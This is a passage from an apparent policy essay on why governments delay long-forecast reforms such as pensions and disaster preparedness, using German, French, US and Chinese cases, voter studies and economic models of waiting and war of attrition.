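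The politicians had some grounds for optimism. In 2007 the contribution rate was 19.9% of wages, and official forecasters expected it to rise. It fell instead, and has been 18.6% since 2018. The labour ministry's *Stabilität und Gerechtigkeit in der Rente auch in Zukunft* (BMAS, 2026) attributes this to more employment among women and more immigration. But the ministry doubts that either can have the same effect again as the baby boomers retire. Under current law, the ministry expects the standard pension to fall to 46.1% of the average wage by 2050 and the contribution rate to exceed 21% nonetheless.

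The commission delivered its report on 23 June 2026. It proposed linking the pension age to life expectancy from 2031, which would raise it by about six months every ten years. It also proposed abolishing early retirement without deductions after 45 years of contributions, and having workers and employers pay into an investment fund modelled on Sweden's. Its 33 recommendations include a "prompt" rise from 63 to 64 in the earliest age at which people with long contribution records can retire (Alterssicherungskommission, 2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to implement the proposals in full, saying "Failure is not an option" (AP, *Germany's leader pledges to reform a creaking pension system*, 2026).

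By November the labour ministry had postponed the "prompt" rise to 64 until 2032 and kept early retirement after 45 years, with tighter rules about which years count. In eastern state elections, Merz's Christian Democrats and their Social Democratic partners had both campaigned against abolishing early retirement, and 69% of respondents in a national poll wanted to keep it. In early December the coalition agreed to let people with 45 years retire only one year before the normal age, instead of two, after a transition lasting until 2047. The employer-funded German Economic Institute calculated that this compromise would give up three quarters of the savings possible by 2047.

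Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Rentenpaket wird verschoben* (2026) reports that the government postponed the cabinet's decision on the pension package from December until 2027, partly because younger Christian Democrats wanted the investment fund in the same bill. The government still intends the law to take effect on 1 January 2028. Workers and employers would then pay an extra 0.5% of wages into the fund, rising later to 2%. This would be a policy investment, but it has not yet been enacted.

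### China and the effect of elections

If fear of voters were the main cause of delay, a government that never faces them should act sooner. China is a useful test because its leaders predicted the problem themselves. In September 1980 the Communist Party's Central Committee published an open letter asking members to have only one child. In response to the worry that the policy would make the population old, the letter said that ageing would take at least forty years to appear and that the country could take measures in advance. It also suggested that the government could adopt a different population policy after about thirty years.

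Some Chinese demographers thought thirty years was too long. Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a party school in Shanxi province, argued for letting couples have two children with a gap between them. From 1985 the authorities allowed him to try this in Yicheng, a rural county. Over the next fifteen years, its population grew more slowly than China's as a whole. This suggested that a strict limit was unnecessary, but the national policy stayed in place.

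China's 2000 census implied a birth rate of only about 1.2 children per woman. Family-planning officials suspected that parents were hiding births, as some did to avoid fines, and kept using a figure of about 1.8, though even that was too low to replace the population. Groups of leading demographers appealed to the government in 2004 and 2009 to relax the one-child policy. In 2013 the government decided to allow a second child for couples in which one partner was an only child, and from January 2016 it let all couples have two. Annual births then fell from about 18 million in 2016 to 9.5 million in 2024, so the change did little to slow ageing. An earlier change might not have done much either, as birth rates also fell in neighbouring countries that had no such limit.

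China also took a long time to raise its pension age, though this was a simpler matter. Under rules from the 1950s, men could retire at 60, women in office jobs at 55 and women in manual jobs at 50. Officials began discussing a later age publicly in about 2008. When the labour ministry called this inevitable in 2012, more than nine in ten respondents to an online poll by the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party newspaper, objected. The party leadership committed to a gradual rise in November 2013. In 2015 the responsible minister promised a plan by 2017 and a start about five years later, but no plan appeared in 2017.

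In 2019 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institute, projected that China's main urban pension fund would run out by 2035. That year the government cut employers' contribution rates. The legislature's standing committee did not receive a bill to raise the pension age until 10 September 2024, and passed it three days later. In January 2025 the pension age began a 15-year rise to 63 for men and to 58 or 55 for women. The minimum contribution period will rise from 15 years to 20 between 2030 and 2039.

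The one-child policy is the best example of how fast China's government could act once it had decided to. Early in 1980 a group led by Song Jian, a missile scientist, published projections that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women continued to have three children each. The open letter followed within months, and the policy immediately imposed enormous hardship on families for the sake of a distant benefit. No elected government in these four records has attempted anything comparable. Acting so fast is dangerous because the forecast or the remedy may be wrong. Chinese birth rates had already fallen by more than half in the 1970s, before the one-child policy began.

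The absence of elections did not make China's leaders decide sooner to correct the one-child policy, which they kept in place after 2000, or to raise the pension age. China took 12 years from the party's commitment to raise the pension age to the first increase. Germany took nine, from an official commission's recommendation in 2003 to 2012, and France took 20 from the White Paper. One country can't settle whether elections cause delay, and Chinese leaders do worry about public anger even though nobody can vote them out. But China's record makes it hard to believe that elections alone explain the delays elsewhere.

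### The lags compared

Each lag in the table ends in the year when a law's main measures began. The US lags start from trustees' reports, and the French lags start from the White Paper, although official committees had raised the problem from about 1986. Germany and China have no single obvious document, so their lags start from the first clear official commitment to deal with the problem. The exception is China's birth limits, where the lag starts from the leadership's own forecast.

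These choices greatly affect the length of the lag. The Chinese lag on birth limits is 36 years if it starts with the open letter, but six if it starts in 2010, the year the letter had suggested for a change of policy. The American lag on today's shortfall is long on any reasonable choice, but it ranges from 16 to 41 years.

The lags also don't account for reversals. France's increase in the pension age to 64 took effect in 2023, 32 years after the White Paper. It would count as completed action even though the government suspended it three years later. Germany's 2005 reform counts in full, although the 48% guarantee has since overridden part of it. All figures run to the end of 2026, and "at least" means the lag is still growing.

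| Problem | Forecast accepted | Law took effect | Lag in years | With another start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: shortfall of the 1970s | 1974, first large long-range deficit in a trustees' report | 1979 | 5 | 4 from 1975, when spending overtook income |
| US: shortfall of the early 1980s | 1980, trustees warn that the retirement fund may soon run short | 1983 | 3 | 1 from 1982, when the fund began to borrow |
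| US: today's shortfall | 1994, trustees bring the depletion date forward to 2029 | None | At least 32 | 41 from 1985, when the date was 2049; 16 from 2010, when costs overtook tax revenue |
| France: private-sector pensions | 1991, White Paper | 1994 | 3 | 8 from 1986 |
| France: civil servants' pensions | 1991, White Paper | 2004 | 13 | 18 from 1986 |
| France: pension age above 60 | 1991, White Paper | 2011 | 20 | 25 from 1986 |
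| Germany: first reform | 1987, start of the talks that led to the 1989 law | 1992 | 5 | 3 from 1989, when parliament voted |
| Germany: sustainability factor | 1997, Kohl's law, later suspended | 2005 | 8 | 2 from 2003, when a commission proposed the factor |
| Germany: costs after the mid-2020s | 2018, government appoints a commission on the years after 2025 | None; planned for 2028 | At least 8 | 1 from 2025, when the government decided on a new commission |
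| China: limits on births | 1980, open letter forecasts ageing | 2016 | 36 | 6 from 2010, when the letter suggested a new policy |
| China: pension age | 2013, party commits itself to a rise | 2025 | 12 | 45 from the 1980 letter |

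## What does delay cost, and when is waiting reasonable?

A government that accepts a forecast and then does nothing for 32 years can have good reasons for waiting. Later generations will probably be richer, and money that a government doesn't spend on a distant problem can go to a nearer one. Forecasters will also know more in ten years. And the next government may undo whatever this one does, as Schröder's did with Kohl's pension law.

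### The case for waiting

The trustees project long-run wage growth of 1.1% a year after inflation, according to the American Academy of Actuaries. At that rate, a worker in 2060 will earn about 45% more than a worker today. Even if the payroll tax has risen from 12.4% to 17.3% by then, that worker will have over a third more left after paying it. Most countries tax people on higher incomes more heavily, so it isn't obvious why Congress should tax a cleaner more in 2026 to spare a better-paid cleaner in 2060.

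Economists account for the other uses of money by discounting future costs. If a government can earn 3% a year after inflation by using its money elsewhere, it needs only $55 today to cover a $100 bill due in 20 years. The $55 is the bill's present value, and the 3% is the discount rate. People who expect their descendants to be richer often choose a higher rate, because an extra dollar matters less to richer people.

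Uncertainty is another argument for waiting. In *Fiscal Uncertainty and How to Deal with It*, Auerbach (2014) quotes Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, who thought it "kind of a crazy thing to do" to base policy on budget forecasts beyond the next decade. Summers pointed out that even five years ahead, the 90% confidence interval for the federal deficit was 10% of GDP wide.

Henry Aaron, an economist at the Brookings Institution, argues in *The Economics and Politics of Long-term Budget Projections* that a longer budget window can make decisions worse. Errors grow with distance, and 75-year forecasts require assumptions about things nobody can predict, such as medical technology. In Congressional Budget Office projections from 2005, reproduced in a summary of the paper (Brookings 2016), the federal government would owe 449% of GDP in 2050 or have savings equal to 124% of GDP,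 depending on the assumptions about taxes and spending. Aaron would cut the window for Medicare from 75 years to 25.

He makes an exception for Social Security, where he thinks forecasters can predict the main variables reliably, so Congress can't use his argument about windows to excuse delay on pensions. But he also argues that early action can make later action harder or impossible, and that if only a poor measure can pass today, it may be better to wait for different politics. That could justify waiting on pensions if there is some reason to expect the politics to improve, though the good options may get weaker in the meantime. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, abolishing the ceiling on taxed earnings would once have closed the whole Social Security gap but would now close about half of it.

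### Why uncertainty can call for earlier action

Auerbach, an economist at Berkeley, wrote his paper for the same Brookings event as Aaron and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. A household that is unsure of its future income should save more, because a spare thousand dollars is worth more after a job loss than after a pay rise. The household may regret the saving if nothing goes wrong, just as people may regret insuring a house that never burns down. (Formally, the argument requires the third derivative of the utility function, which relates income to well-being, to be positive. Economists generally consider this a reasonable assumption.)

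Taxes give governments a further reason to save. The harm a tax does by discouraging work and investment rises roughly with the square of the tax rate. Auerbach imagines a future government that expects to need a top rate of 60% but might need 48% or 72%. If those two rates are equally likely, the average of their squares is 3,744, compared with 3,600 for a rate certain to be 60%, so the uncertainty adds 4% to the expected harm. Saving now would lower whichever rate the government ends up needing, and would do the most good if that rate were 72%.

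He accepts that richer descendants might reasonably pay more, but only up to a point. Taxes that took half their income could do too much damage. They may also live longer and so need their money for more years.

His argument is that uncertainty should add to whatever a government ought to save anyway, but it doesn't settle what that amount is. For pensions, though, Lee and Tuljapurkar were almost sure there was a gap, even if they couldn't tell whether it was trivial or enormous. Their 1998 study, which Auerbach cites, put the 75-year Social Security gap between 0.2% and 6.5% of taxable payroll with 95% confidence.

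Auerbach and Hassett (1999), in *Uncertainty and the Design of Long-Run Fiscal Policy*, built a model of an economy with overlapping generations and found that uncertainty generally calls for faster action. They then assumed that governments seldom pass major reforms. In that case, a government should save even more if it does act, because it may not get another chance. But it may also prefer to do nothing, especially when the reform would mean higher taxes or lower benefits, because it can't later compensate today's elderly for their losses. The best policy might then be very cautious most of the time, with "occasional periods of apparent irresponsibility".

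*Optimal Long-Run Fiscal Policy* (Auerbach and Hassett, 2002) assumes that one major reform rules out another for a generation. Passing a reform now therefore means giving up the chance to pass one later, and the paper examines when it is worth waiting. This is probably the best theoretical defence of inaction on pensions. The assumption fits Germany and France badly, because both countries have reformed their pensions several times since 1989. It fits the United States better, where Congress has passed no major pension reform since 1983. Even there, the benefit of waiting shrinks as the reserves run down, because Congress will soon have to act anyway.

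### What eight years of delay would cost Social Security

The trustees calculate the size of the single permanent change needed to keep Social Security solvent through 2100 if it started now, or if Congress waited until the combined reserves ran out in 2034. The first two rows of this table come from Huston, and the third comes from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget.

| Measure | Starting in 2026 | Starting in 2034 |
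|---|---|---|
| Raise the 12.4% payroll tax | by 4.25 points | by 4.90 points |
| Cut all benefits | by 25.2% | by 28.5% |
| Cut benefits for new beneficiaries only | by 30% | Ending them entirely would not be enough |

One year of revisions to the forecast can change the required tax rise about as much as an eight-year delay. In their 2025 report, the trustees estimated that an immediate rise of 3.65 points would be enough. Their revisions since then have added 0.60 points, compared with 0.65 points for waiting eight years.

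The later tax rise is about 15% larger because taxpayers have fewer years in which to fill the gap, not because the gap grows. The Center for Retirement Research (2026) at Boston College explains the 75-year gap as the present value of scheduled benefits minus the present value of future revenue and the existing reserves. The trustees put it at $29.3 trillion. Waiting changes neither the scheduled benefits nor the revenue from existing taxes, so the present value of the gap stays about the same.

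The two tax figures support this. A tax rise of 4.25 points over 75 years has to raise as much, in present value, as a rise of 4.90 points over the last 67. The two amounts are equal if the first eight years account for about 13% of the present value of all taxed earnings. That share is about right, because eight years is 11% of 75 and discounting gives the early years somewhat more weight.

Delay changes who pays. If Congress raised the payroll tax in 2034 instead of 2026, someone earning $60,000 a year would avoid about $2,550 a year until then, or some $20,000 in all, counting the employer's half of the tax. Someone earning the same after 2034 would owe about $390 a year more, for an entire career, than if Congress had acted in 2026. If Congress cut benefits instead, the people who gained from delay would be those who drew full pensions in the meantime.

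A late, large tax rise also does more harm than an early, small one, by the rule of squares, but the difference here is small. If we count only the payroll tax and weight each year by its share of taxed earnings, the rise in 2034 would do about 1% more harm overall than the one in 2026. If Congress could somehow wait until half of the discounted earnings had passed, it would have to raise the tax by 8.5 points, and the harm would be about 6.5% greater.

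Delay looks costlier for the federal budget as a whole, because the government borrows more while it waits. In *The Economic Effects of Waiting to Stabilize Federal Debt*, the Congressional Budget Office used 2021 projections to simulate policies that would stop debt from growing faster than GDP. If the government waited from 2026 to 2036 to start raising income taxes, GDP in 2051 would be 2.6% lower, because government borrowing would have absorbed savings that could have financed private investment and the higher tax rates would discourage work. If it cut benefits instead, the same delay would leave GDP 0.2% higher, because people would work more to make up for the deeper cuts.

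Delaying the tax rise by ten years would benefit people born between 1940 and 1979, by 0.2% to 0.9% of their lifetime consumption, and hurt people born after 1999. Delaying the benefit cuts would hurt, among others, the poorest third of people born since 1980. The office adds that later generations would probably still be better off than earlier ones in absolute terms, which supports part of the case for waiting.

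The office also assumes that people learn of the change at once, whenever it is due to start. But a government that delays usually hasn't decided what to do, so nobody can prepare. The simulation leaves out the risk of a fiscal crisis as well. For both reasons, it probably understates the cost of delay.

*The Long-Term U.S. Fiscal Gap* (Shaviro 2009) distinguishes delaying a decision from delaying the date it takes effect. Shaviro doubts that anyone can say with confidence whether today's generations are taking too much from later ones, and he thinks the main harm of delay is waste. For pensions, Congress could decide in 2026 on a tax rise that began in 2034. Workers after 2034 would still pay the full 4.90 points, but everyone would have eight years' notice. A 40-year-old could use the time to save more or plan a later retirement. A 65-year-old has much less room to adjust, so reformers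 often exempt older people. This is also why a reform that comes too late to exempt them is so abrupt.

### When delay raises the real cost

A pension gap grows at roughly the rate of interest, so waiting changes who pays the bill and when, but adds little to its present value. Other problems grow faster. For example, a city might suspect that chemicals are leaking from an old landfill towards its wells. It can seal the site now for $1 billion. If it waits 20 years and the leak proves real, cleaning up will cost $3 billion. If there is no leak, sealing the site would have been a waste of money.

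Call the cost of acting now C, and the cost of acting n years later kC, so that k is 3 here. The problem arrives with probability p, and the discount rate is r. Acting now costs C for certain. Waiting costs kC with probability p, and because that payment is n years away, its expected present value is p × kC ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ. Waiting is therefore cheaper only if

**p × k < (1 + r)ⁿ**

At a discount rate of 3%, the right-hand side after 20 years is 1.81. If the city's engineers are 95% sure of the leak, the left-hand side is 0.95 × 3, or 2.85, so the city should act now. Sealing the site would cost $1 billion, while waiting would cost an expected $1.58 billion in present value. If the engineers think the chance is 30%, the left-hand side is only 0.9, and the city should wait, at an expected cost of $0.50 billion. At that probability, sealing the site now would be worthwhile only if the later clean-up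 cost more than six times as much.

As the forecast becomes more reliable, p approaches 1 and drops out. Waiting is then cheaper only if k is smaller than (1 + r)ⁿ, meaning that the cost of a remedy grows more slowly than invested money. A cost that triples in 20 years grows by about 5.6% a year. To justify waiting, a mayor who accepts that the leak is certain has to argue that the city's money would earn more than 5.6% a year elsewhere. At a discount rate of 7%, waiting would be cheaper even with a certain leak, so people who agree about the forecast can still disagree about what to do.

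For pensions, acting now and waiting are nearly equal on this test, so the choice depends on who should pay, how much notice they should have, and how much harm the taxes do.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares acting now with waiting the full n years, but it leaves out what the city could learn in between. Suppose the engineers put the chance of a leak at 70%, and a five-year study would settle whether the site will leak. Sealing it now is still cheaper than waiting 20 years, which has an expected cost of $1.16 billion. But if the clean-up cost rises steadily, waiting five years for the study has an expected cost of only $0.79 billion, less than either. If the chance of a leak is 95%, the study is no longer worth waiting for, because the expected cost of a five-year delay rises to $1.08 billion. A government can reasonably wait for information if it expects to get it soon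 and if the answer could change its decision. Governments had little left to learn about ageing, since most of the future pensioners had already been born.

Governments can also take partial measures. Diamond (2014), in *Comment on Alan Auerbach, Fiscal Uncertainty and How to Deal with It*, lists automatic adjustments, laws that take effect later, and extra saving. For health care, Auerbach suggests that governments save money now and reorganise the system later, because nobody yet knows which reforms would control costs and reorganising twice would be expensive. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, in *Discussing the Uncertainty of Long-Term Budget Projections*, describes a proposal by David Kamin of New York University that Congress aim for 75-year solvency in Social Security and let taxes and benefits adjust automatically to maintain it.

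The formula can also include the risk of repeal. If an early measure has a probability q of surviving and is otherwise a complete waste, waiting is cheaper when q × p × k is less than (1 + r)ⁿ. With even odds of survival, the city that was 95% sure of its leak should wait. So even a government with a perfect forecast might wait because it fears its successors will repeal the measure. But repeal rarely wastes everything. If Congress raised the payroll tax and a later Congress lowered it again, the fund would keep the money it had collected. Auerbach also gives examples of laws that were repealed and laws that lasted. Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act little more than a year after passing it in 1988, while the higher retirement age it approved in 1983 began on schedule in 2000.

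Some losses cannot be repaired later at any price, and then kC has no meaning. If the chemicals would ruin the wells permanently, the city has to compare the cost of sealing the site with the value of the water. If the water is worth $10 billion, a 30% chance of losing it in 20 years is an expected loss of $1.66 billion in present value. The city should therefore pay the $1 billion to seal the site now, even though waiting made sense at the same odds when it could still clean up afterwards. Early action can also do irreversible harm. By the time China's leaders ended the one-child policy, many parents who had wanted a second child were too old to have one.

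## Do voters punish governments that act early?

Even a minister who is sure that acting now would be cheaper may expect to lose an election over it. Voters pay the higher tax this year, but the benefit arrives several elections later, when another party may be in office and take the credit. If voters are short-sighted, or "myopic" in political science terms, a government that wants to be re-elected will wait. The best-known evidence for this explanation comes from American spending on natural disasters, where the government can pay before or after a flood.

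### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether the president's party did better in US counties that had received more federal disaster spending. They looked separately at relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences, firefighter training and plans for earthquakes. Their data covered some 3,100 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Because counties differ in many ways besides their exposure to disasters, they compared each county with itself at other elections and adjusted for the national swing.

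Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief won votes for the president's party, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. In a separate calculation from national totals, they estimated that about $27,000 of extra relief won one more vote. Presidents and Congress accordingly spent about $3 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004, and $195 million a year on preparedness.

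This pattern looks expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that when a county's preparedness spending was 1% higher over two election cycles, disaster damage in the next cycle was 0.105% lower. National damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a 0.105% reduction is about $49.4 million. One per cent of preparedness spending was $6.7 million, which works out to $7.37 of damage avoided in one cycle for each dollar spent.

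A levee keeps working after that, though less well as it ages. They assumed that its value falls by 6% a year and that money could earn 4% elsewhere, so the saving in each four-year cycle is worth about two thirds of the previous one. In today's money, the savings are roughly $5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on, totaling about $15.

Other researchers often repeat the $15, but it is a rough estimate. The statistical error in the 0.105 alone gives a 95% range of about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund. Those were presumably the most urgent, so the next project would probably save less. Still, even $3 back for every dollar would be a good investment.

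Healy and Malhotra call the voters myopic, but their own tests suggest that voters may simply have been grateful for a cheque. The only disaster spending that won votes was money paid directly to individuals. Voters ignored relief that paid for something shared, such as clearing debris. They also ignored preparedness projects that a president had started and finished within one term, and large projects did no better than small ones. Voters did not favour spending in the election year over spending a year or two earlier. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to tell whether paying individuals for preparedness would have worked as well.

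### What voters want and what they hear about

Voters may want something different from what they reward in elections. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Support for prevention held up fairly well after respondents read arguments for relief.

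The researchers also described a governor seeking re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or refused to do so. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor was 9.9 percentage points higher if the governor had spent the money. When the spending was for relief, the difference was only 1.5 points.

Survey respondents can approve of a tax without having to pay it, so Gilens and colleagues looked at real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures had asked voters to approve spending on disaster preparedness alone. Voters passed nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. These votes are weak evidence that people will accept a policy investment. One more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, and legislators choose when to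 hold the votes, often just after a disaster. Several of the measures were also bond issues, which leave much of the cost to later taxpayers.

The surveys and the county results can both be right if voters seldom hear about preparedness. Gilens and colleagues told every respondent what the governor had done. Real voters have to find out, and reporters have little reason to cover a flood that a levee prevented. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage to test this, but they describe one suggestive case. In the late 1990s, a federal disaster agency programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and worked with local businesses and leaders. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 points better between 1996 and 2000 in the counties involved than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties may explain it.

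Public attention also fades quickly. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern.

More recent studies have found that voters reward early action in some places. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) examined a programme in Mexico City that helped poorer households cope with water shortages. The party that ran it gained votes in the neighbourhoods that received it, compared with similar ones that did not. The households could see the benefit at home, so the result fits the idea that people reward what reaches them personally. California temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire. *Voter Responses to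 Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found that this had no overall effect on support for incumbents, and raised it slightly only where insurers had previously caused limited disruption.

Elections can also work against preparedness when preparing means enforcing rules. Karagul makes this argument about Turkey in *Short-Sighted Demands, Long-Term Consequences*, using differences in damage between neighbouring municipalities in the 2023 earthquake.

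### Do politicians misread their voters?

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly below half and set out to explain why voters oppose such investment, while Gilens and colleagues cite the same figure as evidence of support. Gilens and colleagues' reading seems fairer, because the federal government had been giving preparedness only about 3% of what it spent on the two.

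Information increased support for preparedness slightly. Some respondents read that earlier investment could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, and they allocated about $5 million more to preparedness. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference.

If voters are this willing, legislators may be misjudging them. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed both groups and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues report that, on average, people wanted their state to spend about six times as much on each. But state legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief, and they admitted being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness.

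Gilens and colleagues also cite a Canadian study by Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, in which local politicians were more likely to support long-term investment if they thought voters looked beyond the short term. The causation could run the other way, since a politician who dislikes a project may find it convenient to blame voters. But a false belief about voters can delay a policy as much as a true one, and it is hard to correct because a politician who never tries the policy never sees how voters would react.

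### Impatience or distrust

People may reject a long-term policy because they care less about the distant future or because they doubt that the promised benefit will arrive. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, designed an experiment about Social Security to distinguish between these reasons. In 2008, they presented a sample of Americans with a reform that would modestly raise taxes and trim benefits now to avoid much larger tax rises and benefit cuts later. Some respondents read that, without the reform, a crisis would come in five years, and others read that it would come in forty.

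Jacobs and Matthews (2013) report in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* that support for a reform was nearly 20% higher when it would pay off in five years rather than forty. But the delay mattered only to people with little trust in government, while those with more trust supported both versions about equally. The more trusting respondents spent as long reading the description as everyone else and understood the timing just as well, so they hadn't simply skipped over the dates. The delay had less effect on respondents who were told that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping". The researchers found little sign that people cared less about later benefits or worried that they would die before seeing them.

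Voters who distrust governments can easily look impatient. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 2% chance each year that some government will divert the money set aside for a reform. She then gives the reform a 90% chance of lasting five years and a 45% chance of lasting forty. She will more readily support a reform whose benefits arrive in five years than one whose benefits arrive in forty, even if she cares about both dates equally. Her distrust is reasonable, given that Schröder suspended Kohl's pension law before it took effect, and French politicians agreed to suspend the rise in the pension age little more than two years after it began.

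Impatience still plays a small part. In Bechtel and Mannino's survey, the most patient people gave about $2 million more of the $100 million to preparedness than the least patient. In Christensen and Rapeli's *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, people chose between policies that differed in several ways, including when they would pay off, and slightly preferred earlier rewards.

Support for such taxes also depends on trust in the body that handles the money. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) reports three further experiments on taxes for public investment. Americans, especially conservatives, trusted local government and the military to do the work far more than they trusted Congress, according to *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods with their taxes*, a summary of the research. They were also willing to pay more if the revenue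 went into a dedicated trust fund. These findings offer limited help with pensions, because Social Security has had trust funds for decades and Congress runs the programme.

Even a trustworthy government may still find pension reform difficult. Average support for the reform in the 2008 experiment was only 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), an early version of the paper, reports that delay put people off most when the researchers encouraged them to think about the short-term cost to themselves. Opponents of the reform would do the same in a real campaign.

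### Pension reforms and the next election

Disaster preparedness is an easy test of whether voters will accept early action, because it costs them so little. The federal government was spending less than a dollar per American per year on it. Closing the Social Security gap through the payroll tax would take about $2,550 a year from someone earning $60,000, counting the employer's half. Changes to Social Security are also far more visible. A voter may never hear about a new levee but would notice having to work two years longer before retiring.

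Politicians can hide some of the losses they impose by delaying them. Jacobs and Matthews describe the political scientist Paul Pierson's influential argument that Reagan and Thatcher made punishment less likely by scheduling their deepest pension cuts more than a decade ahead. Both won their next elections easily. But the 1983 act in the United States also imposed costs almost at once, and Reagan still carried 49 of the 50 states in November 1984.

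German elections are harder to interpret. Kohl won in 1990, a year after parliament passed his first pension reform, but reunification dominated that election. He lost in 1998 to Schröder, who had promised to reverse Kohl's second reform. Schröder then cut future pensions in 2001 and narrowly won again in 2002. The Social Democrats and Christian Democrats later raised the pension age to 67 together. At the next election, in 2009, the Social Democrats' share of the vote fell from 34% to 23%, while the Christian Democrats' share fell by about one point. Perhaps left-wing voters minded the later pension age much more, but they had other reasons to be angry with their party, including its cuts to unemployment benefits.

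Nicolas Sarkozy's government raised France's pension age to 62 in 2010, and he lost the presidency in 2012, during the euro crisis. Emmanuel Macron campaigned in 2022 on raising it to 65 and won, though many people voted for him mainly to keep out his opponent, Marine Le Pen. He lost his majority in the National Assembly two months later. French voters also had ways to resist outside elections, and strikes made Alain Juppé withdraw his pension reform in 1995.

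None of these results isolates the effect of a pension reform, because the economy, the candidates and much else changed too. They probably also make reform look safer than it is. Governments tend to pass reforms when they think they can survive them, so the record leaves out prime ministers who never proposed a pension cut because they expected to lose office over it. The elections do rule out the strong claim that a government that imposes costs early is sure to lose office.

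Support from the opposition seems to make a difference. The main opposition party backed Kohl's 1989 reform, and Democrats and Republicans shared responsibility for the American act of 1983, so angry voters had no obvious alternative, whereas Schröder could offer them one in 1998. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of the researchers behind the prevention surveys, tells officials that a backlash against disaster spending is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain why it is needed.

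Fear of voters therefore explains a lot about how governments act early. Politicians phase in cuts over decades, exempt people close to retirement, and spend little on prevention that nobody will notice. It is much harder to blame voters for the full length of the delays. China's leaders, who do not face elections, took 12 years to begin raising the pension age. In the United States, the retirement fund has about six years left, which is close to the five-year delay in Jacobs and Matthews's experiment, at which people were most willing to pay. If the distance of the benefit had been the main obstacle, Congress should be finding reform easier, but it has still not passed one.

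## Why do parties and organised interests wait when all agree that something must be done?

Few members of Congress deny that Social Security is running short of money. They disagree about who should pay, and as long as each side hopes the other will give way first, both have a reason to wait. Economists have modelled how long such a standoff might last. Political scientists have asked why some standoffs end with everyone paying early, while others leave the cost to people who will retire decades later.

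### A war of attrition

In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) modelled governments that let deficits grow although everybody can see that taxes will have to rise. They treated the delay as a "war of attrition", the biologists' term for a fight in which two animals struggle over a prize until one gives up. In their model, either of two groups can hold up a settlement, and the group that concedes first pays more than half of the new taxes. Until then, both suffer from inflation or whatever else the government uses to cover the deficit. Each group knows how much the delay hurts itself but not how much it hurts the other, so each may wait in the hope that the other will concede first.

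One example is France after the First World War. In autumn 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Conservatives wanted higher taxes on goods, Socialists wanted a levy on capital, and both opposed him. For the next eighteen months the government did nothing about the deficit, while inflation rose sharply and investors moved their money abroad. Raymond Poincaré finally ended the crisis in 1926 with a programme much like the one he had tried in 1924.

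In the model, a group holds out while it expects to gain more from waiting than it loses. It concedes when the two are equal:

**c = h × G**

Here c is the cost to the group of waiting one more period, minus what it saves by not yet paying its share, and h is the chance that the other side will yield in that period, given that it hasn't already. G is how much better off the group would be if the other side yielded. It equals (2α − 1) × B, where B is the total bill and α is the share the loser pays.

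Suppose unions and employers have to divide a bill of $100 billion. Whoever concedes will pay 70% and the other side will pay the rest, so winning is worth $40 billion. If another year of deadlock costs the unions $4 billion, they should hold out while the chance that employers will yield that year is above 10%. The unions can't tell how badly employers are suffering, but they can imagine twenty equally likely possibilities. Employers would yield in the first year in six of these, in the second year in two, and in the third year in one.

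The chance that employers concede in the first year is 6 in 20, which makes waiting worth $12 billion to the unions, so they wait. If employers hold firm, 14 possibilities remain. The chance in the second year is 2 in 14, which makes waiting worth $5.7 billion, and the unions wait again. In the third year the chance is 1 in 12, and waiting is worth only $3.3 billion. Unless they expect better odds later, the unions now concede and pay their $70 billion, having already lost $8 billion by waiting. They would have done better to concede at the start, but they could not have known that then.

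If the two sides had to split the bill equally, winning would be worth nothing and neither would gain by waiting. The unions would also concede at once if they knew that employers could outlast them. A more unequal split prolongs the delay. If the loser had to pay 90%, winning would be worth $80 billion, and the unions would still be holding out in the third year.

Anything that makes deadlock more bearable prolongs it. Alesina and Drazen had in mind arrangements such as wages that rise automatically with prices, but Social Security's reserves have the same effect, because waiting costs either side very little while the reserves last. If waiting cost the unions $0.1 billion a year instead of $4 billion, they would hold out for a 0.3% chance of winning. On this reasoning, neither party is likely to concede much before the money is nearly gone, which is what happened in 1983.

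### When governments give way

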